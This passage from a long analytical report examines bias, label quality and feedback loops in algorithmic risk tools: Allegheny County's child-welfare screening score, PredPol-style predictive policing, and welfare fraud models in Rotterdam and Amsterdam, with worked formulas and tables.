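| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% |
| Self-inflicted injury, ages 7 to 17 | 0.03% | 0.65% |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% |

Injuries from assault were 17 times as common among the highest-scoring children, while injuries from falls, which happen in every kind of home, were only 1.4 times as common. This is the pattern one would hope to see if the score tracks abuse. But some of the injuries came before the referral, and a doctor who suspects an assault may report it, so the score could partly reflect the injury instead of predicting it.

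For the second version, the developers also counted only visits after a referral, and compared high-risk children with all others. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. For example, if 10 in 100 of the other children had an injury, an odds ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 in 100 high-risk children had one.

| Hospital visit after a referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
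|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score is therefore informative about danger, but less so for Black children than for others, possibly because Black families' records contain more traces of official attention that have little to do with a child's safety. The table can't confirm this explanation, since the groups may also differ in hospital use and in their background rate of injury.

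The developers included cancer as a check, because neglect shouldn't cause it. They conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only, since the overall result for cancer isn't statistically significant. But among children who aren't Black, the cancer result is significant and slightly larger than the result for injuries from abuse. Cancer is rare, so this difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that high-scoring children are more likely to use this hospital or are in worse health generally, in which case some of the link with injuries isn't due to maltreatment.

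The developers' project page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Centre for Social Data Analytics), lists a later version of the injury study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020. In Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomly gave staff access to a similar score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency. Only 4 per cent of the children involved were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to Pittsburgh.

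### When screeners disagree with the score

Staff in Allegheny County have never followed the screening tool automatically. While the first version was in use, they investigated 61 per cent of the referrals it marked as "mandatory" and 31 per cent of those in the lowest category.

Some of these overrides seem to have been well informed. During the first year, a technical fault showed screeners some wrong scores. The county's 2024 review describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, better than the wrong ones. The screeners must have been using other information, such as the caller's account or the family's file. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the test wasn't very demanding.

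The same review summarises interviews with screeners by Kawakami and colleagues. The screeners built a story of what was happening in each family and used it to decide whether to trust the score. They didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, so some reran the tool with slightly different details to see what changed. Some also felt pressure to go along with the tool. The audit cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that the screeners' overrides produced smaller racial disparities than always following the tool would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the tool to work without people, so the fairer comparison is with decisions before 2016.

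*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past or missed the family's circumstances, and they seldom changed their decision. They weren't opposed to algorithms in principle. Their objections are reasonable, but always finding a reason to keep a first opinion may be a habit.

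An episode in late 2017 shows more clearly what screeners thought important. Several staff had left or were on medical leave, and calls were increasing. Without telling senior managers, the remaining staff stopped running the tool on each new call. Instead, they sorted referrals by what the caller had alleged, leaving out the family's history, into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. A week or two later, some referrals in the last pile turned out to have high scores.

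The county treated this as a process failure and began monitoring the flow of calls. It wants staff to move away from what it calls an "allegation-only focus" and give more weight to long-term risk. Screeners asked for the current allegation to be included in the model, and the developers agreed. This reflects a serious disagreement about values, over whether the state should enter a home only because of what someone says is happening there now, or also because of what has happened to similar families. The old screening decisions and removal orders both affect the score, but they can't establish which view is right.

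### Where these tools are in use

Allegheny County's website still described the tool as part of its screening process in October 2026. The county's 2024 review lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and in Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon stopped using its algorithm after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and that California's state agency abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. According to the audit, agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools by 2021, and agencies in at least 11 states were using them.

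### Values in the court order and in the design

The removal order is the record in the county's database most likely to express a societal value, because it is a court's binding decision. But the model learns which families the agency and the courts have separated in the past, not the standard the judge applied. It learns this from facts such as a father's time in jail, which a judge might consider irrelevant or never hear about.

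Many of the values in the tool came from decisions people made while building it. The developers call the level of risk that justifies action "admittedly normative". The county set the threshold for its original "mandatory" category to include as many children at heightened risk of death or near-fatal injury as possible. It also chose to judge a household by its highest-scoring child. Unlike a screener's unwritten habits, these choices are documented, so people can object to them.

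Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, and the county's review reports that their reactions were mostly negative. Participants worried about surveillance and racism, and some said the money would be better spent on families than on predicting which of them will lose their children. The county replies that participants hadn't seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps. That is a fair response to the concern about racism, but it doesn't address the objection about spending.

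The county has suggested that it might replace the single score, which people describe as "harm", with separate scores for different outcomes. A screener could then see whether a family's history points towards an injured child, another phone call or a court order.

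## What does predictive policing show?

Allegheny County's screening tool scores families whom somebody has already reported, but predictive policing software can affect what enters the records. Police departments use it to decide where to send patrols, and officers record what they find there. If a department then retrains the software on those records, it creates a feedback loop, in which a model's predictions affect the data it later learns from.

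### Forecasting places

The best-studied system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. (The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.) PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet square, about the size of a city block, and for each shift it lists the boxes where crime seems most likely. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

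The method comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. The expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum covers every earlier crime in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ more crimes on average, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. With invented values of 0.05 for μₙ, 0.5 for θ and 0.2 for ω, one burglary raises the next day's rate from 0.05 to about 0.13. Ten days after the burglary, the rate is down to about 0.06.

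The software has data only on crimes that were recorded. The public reports some of these, and officers discover others on patrol or during a search. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make around 80 per cent of reports, and police at the scene make about 6 per cent. The mix depends on the offence, because car theft victims have a reason to call the police and drug buyers do not. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) therefore treats misdemeanour records as a better guide to enforcement priorities than to the amount of crime.

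### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol's published algorithm on crimes that officers mostly discover themselves.

They first estimated drug use without police data, by combining a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics with answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Estimated drug use rates were fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were not. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

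Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all groups.

At this stage, the simulated patrols didn't affect the records. To create a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose increasingly above the rate elsewhere. Since the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows that a loop could form but not how strong it would be.

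The comparison with the survey is rough. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), Lum's own summary, points out that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. A national survey may not describe Oakland exactly, and a map of drug users doesn't show where dealers work. Still, only a very large error could explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

A more serious objection is that PredPol says it advises departments not to use the software for drug offences, because officers have too much discretion over them. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, replies that he and Lum chose drugs because they could compare the records with a survey. He also cites emails in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the things PredPol could predict for San Francisco's police. Journalists later found nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New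 Jersey, so at least one department did use the software for drug offences. But the Oakland result doesn't show how the software treats burglary, which police mostly hear about from victims.

### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to explain how the loop works. Imagine an urn of balls marked A and B, for two areas of a city. Each day:

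1. The department draws a ball, notes the letter and puts the ball back.
2. It sends its only officer to that area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball with the same letter. The chance of a discovery equals the area's crime rate.

The balls represent crime records, so the area with more recorded crime gets more patrols. Suppose that both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each kind. Ignoring the days when the officer finds nothing, the first few rounds might go like this:

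| Crime discovered | Chance that it is in A | Where it happens | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | A | 2 A, 1 B |
| Second | 2/3 | A | 3 A, 1 B |
| Third | 3/4 | A | 4 A, 1 B |

The probability of three discoveries in a row in A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and three in a row in B are just as likely. So half the time, one area has four fifths of the balls after only three discoveries, even though both areas have the same amount of crime. In the long run A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

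If the urn starts with more balls, the outcome depends more on the starting mix and less on luck. The two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their crime rates were equal from then on, the first area would probably keep about 62 per cent of the patrols indefinitely, because of incidents that police had recorded before the software arrived.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation by Chapman and colleagues that produced a similar result. The simulation spread crimes at random over a region and sent police to the ten places that PredPol ranked highest. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

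Now suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. Let y be B's share of the balls. On average, B gains 0.11y balls a day and A gains 0.10(1 − y). The shares stop changing only when B's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

0.11y / (0.11y + 0.10(1 − y)) = y

The only solutions for y, the share of patrols sent to B, are 0 and 1, and Ensign and colleagues prove that y ends up at 1. The department will eventually send all its patrols to B, although it should send only about 52 per cent of them there.

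But this could take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each kind and the draws match the odds, B will have two thirds of the balls only after about 150,000 discovered crimes. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, as PredPol does. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day and used survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The busiest area in Oakland should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols split between it and the second busiest, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

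### Discounting what patrols find

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second one has a different letter. Suppose that A has 90 per cent of the balls, both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent, and for simplicity the mix stays the same for 1,000 days:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 900 | 100 |
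| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of discoveries that count | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes added to the data | 9 | 9 |

With the correction, the new data show the same amount of crime in both areas instead of nine times as much in A. If B's crime rate were 11 per cent, the officer would discover 11 crimes there and on average 9.9 of them would count, which gives the true ratio of 10 to 11. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to the kinds of people they were more likely to interview.

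In the simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the right shares. Filtering PredPol's input the same way brought its predictions close to the true rates, though the predictions still varied a lot.

To apply the correction, a department has to know where its officers went. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, asked departments for this information, and nearly all refused. Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied records of officers responding to less than 2 per cent of PredPol's predictions, but it isn't clear how many responses went unrecorded.

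The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate once they are in an area, so any bias in whom they stop or search remains in the data.

### When the public reports the crime

Reported incidents weaken the loop, because people can call from places that nobody is patrolling. Let a and b be the crime rates in A and B, and suppose that reports follow the true rates and count as much as discoveries. Each day B gains by from discoveries and b from reports, while A gains a(1 − y) and a. The shares now settle where

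y = b(1 + y) / (b(1 + y) + a(2 − y))

The estimated rates for the two busiest areas in Oakland are 2.82 and 3.69 incidents a day. The solution gives the busier area a share of about 60 per cent, which is much closer to the correct 56.7 per cent than to 100. If officers discovered only 6 per cent of the recorded incidents, the error would be less than half a percentage point. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, however, PredPol itself still seemed susceptible to runaway feedback when the data included many reported incidents.

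These calculations assume that people everywhere report the same share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) dropped that assumption in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They simulated crimes in Bogotá, Colombia, matching each district's level of crime to a survey of victims. They then removed a share of each district's crimes, based on how often victims there go to the police, and gave the rest to two forecasting models. Both models predicted too few hotspots in districts with low reporting rates.

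Two invented districts show how a forecast can end up in the wrong place:

| | Low-reporting district | High-reporting district |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 200 | 100 |
| Share that victims report | 30% | 80% |
| Burglaries on record | 60 | 80 |

The software would send patrols to the second district, even though it has half as many burglaries as the first. Akpinar and colleagues didn't simulate patrols, so this error arises even without a feedback loop.

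According to research reviewed by Isaac, unemployed people, people with low incomes and members of most ethnic minorities in Britain were less likely to report crime. A study of American victim surveys from 1973 to 2005 found that victims reported 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), people's willingness to report depends more on whether they think the police are just and legitimate than on whether they think the police are effective. After Milwaukee police officers beat Frank Jude, people in the city's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than researchers would have expected.

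Unequal reporting could therefore have the opposite effect to unequal drug enforcement, sending too few patrols to neighbourhoods that distrust the police. Officers also decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness* describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones. Without local evidence on patrols, reporting and recording, nobody can tell which way a city's burglary records are biased.

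### PredPol's real predictions

For years, researchers had to simulate PredPol because the company didn't publish its predictions. Then the news site Gizmodo found millions of them on an unsecured server. The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021. More than one in 33 US residents lived in places where the software could have influenced patrols, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

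The journalists divided each jurisdiction into census areas, most with between 600 and 3,000 residents, and compared the 5 per cent with the most predictions and the 5 per cent with the fewest against the whole jurisdiction:

| Finding | Jurisdictions, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents | 32 |
| Most-targeted areas had a larger share of households earning under $45,000 | 27 |
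| Least-targeted areas had a larger share of white residents | 28 |

The pattern was widespread but often not strong. The median correlation between the number of predictions and a group's share of residents was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. Some exceptions had simple explanations. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks and other businesses in wealthier white neighbourhoods.

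PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software has no demographic data. If some areas received more predictions, he said, it was because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". He also called the data erroneous, saying that one Texas department had accidentally created too many shifts and that at least 20 others appeared in test reports the company had generated after those departments stopped using the software. The journalists had already discarded predictions from outside each department's period of use.

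The analysis can't show whether MacDonald was right about the reporting rates. If an area has twice as many burglaries per resident as another, an accurate forecast will include it about twice as often. The journalists couldn't check whether the predicted crimes happened, and they rarely knew whether officers had acted on a prediction. In the 11 departments that provided arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests than the rest of the jurisdiction. But arrests in the predicted places were no more common on days with a prediction than on days without one.

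In 2018, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that if Indianapolis used the company's algorithm, Latino residents would experience two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy, but PredPol didn't adopt it, a choice that accuracy alone can't justify. MacDonald said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". He was treating patrols as a service that people who face more crime should get more of. The Markup, in contrast, compares frequent police contact to a pollutant. Crime records can't show which view is right, because they don't record how patrols affect the people who live with them.

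### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a field trial to test whether the software changed whom officers arrested. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

The trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map showing 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and the division's crime analyst on others, in random order, and officers didn't know which map they had. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used data on reported crimes rather than arrests.

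These are the combined figures for the three divisions, after an adjustment for one that had fewer algorithm days:

| | Analyst's maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

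Brantingham and colleagues tested whether the racial mix of arrests differed between the two kinds of day, allowing for differences between the divisions. They found no statistically significant difference overall or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm also chose places with far more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third.

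The trial could have detected a large change in the racial mix of all arrests. But only about 6 per cent of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. Even if the Black share of those arrests had risen by 15 percentage points, the Black share of all arrests would have risen by less than one point.

Too few arrests were made inside the boxes to support a firm conclusion. In the Southwest division, which had most of these arrests, 70 per cent of the people arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76 per cent of those arrested in the algorithm's were Black. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real difference of 15 points.

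The trial compared hotspots chosen by an algorithm with hotspots chosen by analysts, so it could not detect a bias that both shared. It also couldn't isolate a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same streets, so crimes that officers recorded under one method could influence the hotspots later chosen by the other.

Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest. This is a large gap, since only 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public are arrests. They limit their conclusion to place-based forecasts that use a few kinds of reported crime, and accept that pessimism may be justified if a department uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information instead.

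The evidence that the software prevented crime is also limited. At average patrol levels, reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

Semsar and colleagues ran a longer simulation, of 300 days of policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared PredPol with simpler maps of where crimes cluster, in eight scenarios that varied the number of officers, type of crime and reporting rate. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime in six. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight, while patrols based on maps of the most recent month's crimes did so in six.

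When the simulation used all types of crime, the software increasingly favoured sending patrols to white neighbourhoods, so the direction Lum and Isaac found in Oakland isn't universal. However, Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the crimes that actually occurred. Their simulation can show how feedback develops from those records, but not whether the records were already biased.

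### From neighbourhoods to drivers

Only 13 of 38 PredPol customers answered The Markup's questions in 2021, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. One police chief called it "a useless tool". A deputy chief in Elgin, Illinois, described it as "policing bias-by-proxy", according to Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*.

Police still use place-based prediction, though. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a knife-crime model in use at West Midlands Police in England. It warns that feedback is a particular danger with offences that officers discover through stop and search.

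In the United States, some newer systems predict which drivers are worth stopping. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that searches number-plate reader data for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over. According to a September 2026 report by 404 Media, described on Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page, Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime. Retraining such a system on what officers find during these stops would raise the problem of selective labels again.

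Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, even though these forecasts affect everyone who lives there.

Researchers are also developing ways to audit the records before anyone trains a model on them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas to look for inconsistencies. An unusual profile could reflect distrust of the police, a different recording practice or a real difference in crime, so auditors can use the method to decide where to look but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

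### Patrol orders and calls for help

Arrests for offences that officers discover themselves are weak evidence of what the public wants policed. Isaac describes research on New York, where police under Bill Bratton began to concentrate on minor "quality-of-life" offences in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Police who patrolled public housing made none of these arrests in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003, while arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Public concern about marijuana is unlikely to have grown 21-fold, or to have moved from the subway to the housing projects.

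Bratton had chosen the strategy, so the arrests reflect a public official's priority. But a model trained on the arrests would mainly learn which units had been told to pursue that priority and where they worked.

Calls from the public are better evidence, because the caller has chosen to involve the police. This partly supports PredPol's defence that its patrols follow residents' own reports. But someone who reports a burglary may want an arrest, or just a record for an insurance claim, without wanting officers on the street every night. People in Milwaukee who stopped calling may have cared about crime as much as before but no longer trusted the police to help.

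Even the number of calls from residents depends partly on the police. A study of 26 large American cities, which Isaac also reviews, found that a 10 per cent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 per cent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. A city would do better to ask residents, including those who never call, how much patrolling they want and for which offences.

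## What does benefit fraud detection show?

Benefit agencies find much of the wrongdoing they record by choosing whom to check, as police do with drug offences. Many agencies now use a model to help make that choice. They train it on past investigations, using the investigator's finding as the label. Staff then investigate the current claimants or new applicants with the highest scores, and the results can go into the next round of training data.

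### What the files call fraud

Suppose a woman on welfare earns €60 cleaning a neighbour's flat, and the money doesn't appear in her file. She may have hidden it, thought such a small sum didn't count, or reported it in a letter that nobody recorded. If an investigator goes through her bank statements, the file could get the same label in all three cases, and it will have no label if nobody looks.

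Rotterdam marked each past welfare investigation "yes fraud" or "no fraud". According to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and unintended breaches of the rules. The city called these "illegalities", since the law requires people on welfare to report any change in their finances or living situation.

British figures give some idea of how much a label like this can mix fraud with mistakes. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of official correspondence, puts overpayments at 3.2 per cent of benefit spending. The department's reply to an MP in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts fraud at 2.2 per cent. So nearly a third of the overpaid money came from mistakes, and a model trained to predict overpayment would treat them the same way as fraud.

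Most people would think lying is worse than forgetting, but a model trained on a label that combines the two can't learn that. Officials also don't always endorse the rules they apply. A spokesperson for Amsterdam, quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), said that the city had tried for years to trust people and not punish mistakes, but that the national system "obliges municipalities to punish". A penalty in Amsterdam's files may reflect a national law that the city would rather not apply.

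### Rotterdam's list

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked recipients. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and its code. It also obtained the training data, without the labels, because the city had mistakenly left real data in a web page.

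The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' opinions. In WIRED's version of the story, republished by 1619 Education, a caseworker had written that one woman's clothing, make-up or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application, and that note could affect her fraud score. Another input recorded which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many people had the code "0", which the city admitted it didn't understand, and people with that code were more likely than average to get a high score.

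To see what drove the scores, the journalists copied the training data and changed one thing at a time. They made everyone a man, then everyone a woman, and compared the results. They also compared the groups in the unaltered data.

| Comparison | How much more often the first group was flagged | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | 2.2 times | Changing only the language inputs |
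| Women against men | 1.25 times | Changing only sex |
| People with money problems against others | More than twice | Comparing real groups |
| Migrant mothers against single Dutch men | More than 5 times | Changing several inputs together |

Parents were also over-represented among the high scores, by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the factor was 1.09, so most of the effect came from other things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

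None of this shows that the scores were wrong. Without the labels, Lighthouse Reports couldn't check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often, and a model that finds real differences in risk will score some groups higher. But the training data give good reasons to doubt that this model found real differences. About half the people in the data were labelled "yes fraud", compared with 21 per cent of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored highest, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same total size.

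The city had also found its past cases in several different ways: random samples, anonymous tips, "theme" investigations of a particular group (all young men in one neighbourhood, for example) and the model's own earlier lists. Lighthouse Reports points out that this mixture could create a difference between groups where none exists. In the following invented example, men and women break the rules equally often, but tips lead to people who have done so in half of all cases and theme investigations in only a fifth:

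| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a tip | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled fraud | 40 | 10 |
| Investigated as part of a theme | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled fraud | 4 | 16 |
| Labelled fraud, out of 100 | 44 | 26 |

A model trained on these files would rate women as much riskier than men, only because neighbours inform on women more often.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to a version of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before giving up, and that its own tests had found similar biases. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some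 people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The city's code included a script to check whether the model selected certain groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### The childcare benefits scandal

By then the Netherlands had had a much worse case, which came to light in 2019. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

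The algorithm's role in this is less certain. Lighthouse Reports gives it a leading role in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but in its account of Rotterdam calls the extent of that role unclear and describes the algorithm as one of several ways officials chose parents to investigate. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for taking into account whether a claimant was a Dutch national.

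The accusations matter more than the algorithm to anyone who hopes to learn from such files. Tens of thousands of records listed a parent as having committed fraud, and for years the state demanded the money back on that basis. These were binding official decisions, but the public rejected them once it knew what had happened. A model trained on the files in 2018 could not have predicted this rejection.

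### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants for welfare, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid the biases of earlier systems. It consulted academics, the consulting firm Deloitte and its own data protection officer. It also gave Lighthouse Reports several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Few public agencies have tried harder to meet such aims, so the result is more informative than Rotterdam's.

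Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who first reads an application and decides whether to send it to investigators. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each input adds to the score. An application that scored more than 0.56 went to the investigators.

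The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, with cases labelled according to whether they were "investigation-worthy". This label is more accurate than "fraud" because it records a judgement about whether a case deserved attention. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An investigation could end with a rejection, a smaller payment or only a request to correct paperwork. More than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, yet more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy. If both figures describe the same kind of investigation, some applications must have received the label even though investigators found no wrongdoing.

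The training data also contained far more suspicious cases than the model would meet in use. Staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of people under the old process. We can estimate what this does to a score with the formula

real odds = odds implied by the score × (real base odds ÷ training base odds)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7 per cent of real applications are, and nothing else differs, the real odds are 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096. An applicant just over the threshold would then have had about a 9 per cent chance of needing an investigation.

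### Four ways to count a wrong flag

To test for bias, the city had to decide what an unfair model would look like. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants who needed no investigation but were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
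| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantages people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures but Dutch people on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations.

Choosing that measure has a cost. For any group,

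share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

Suppose the city gets the model to wrongly flag 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, while still flagging 34.6 per cent of Dutch applicants and 53 per cent of the others in total. Then 43 per cent of the flags against Dutch applicants are wrong, compared with 28 per cent of those against the others. The gap in the share of flags that are wrong grows from 6 points to 15. With equal shares of applicants wrongly flagged, that gap can disappear only if the model also flags both groups at the same rate.

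The old case files don't show which measure is right. The city's reason for its choice was that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, which seems a good reason. But elected representatives didn't make the choice. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that city council members heard about the project only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years, and that nobody asked them to vote on it.

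The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise it on welfare. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was "disproportionate", but the city went ahead.

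### A bias that staff didn't have

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

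The city had also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. This counts against the obvious explanation that the model copied caseworkers' prejudice against migrants.

This looks very much like the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described in police searches. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, a model trained on the investigated cases would rate Dutch applicants as safer. The figures in the table fit this explanation, since they imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants were judged investigation-worthy. They would also fit a real difference between the groups, or investigators who were stricter with non-Dutch applicants than caseworkers were, and the city's files can't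 settle which explanation is right.

### Changing the weights

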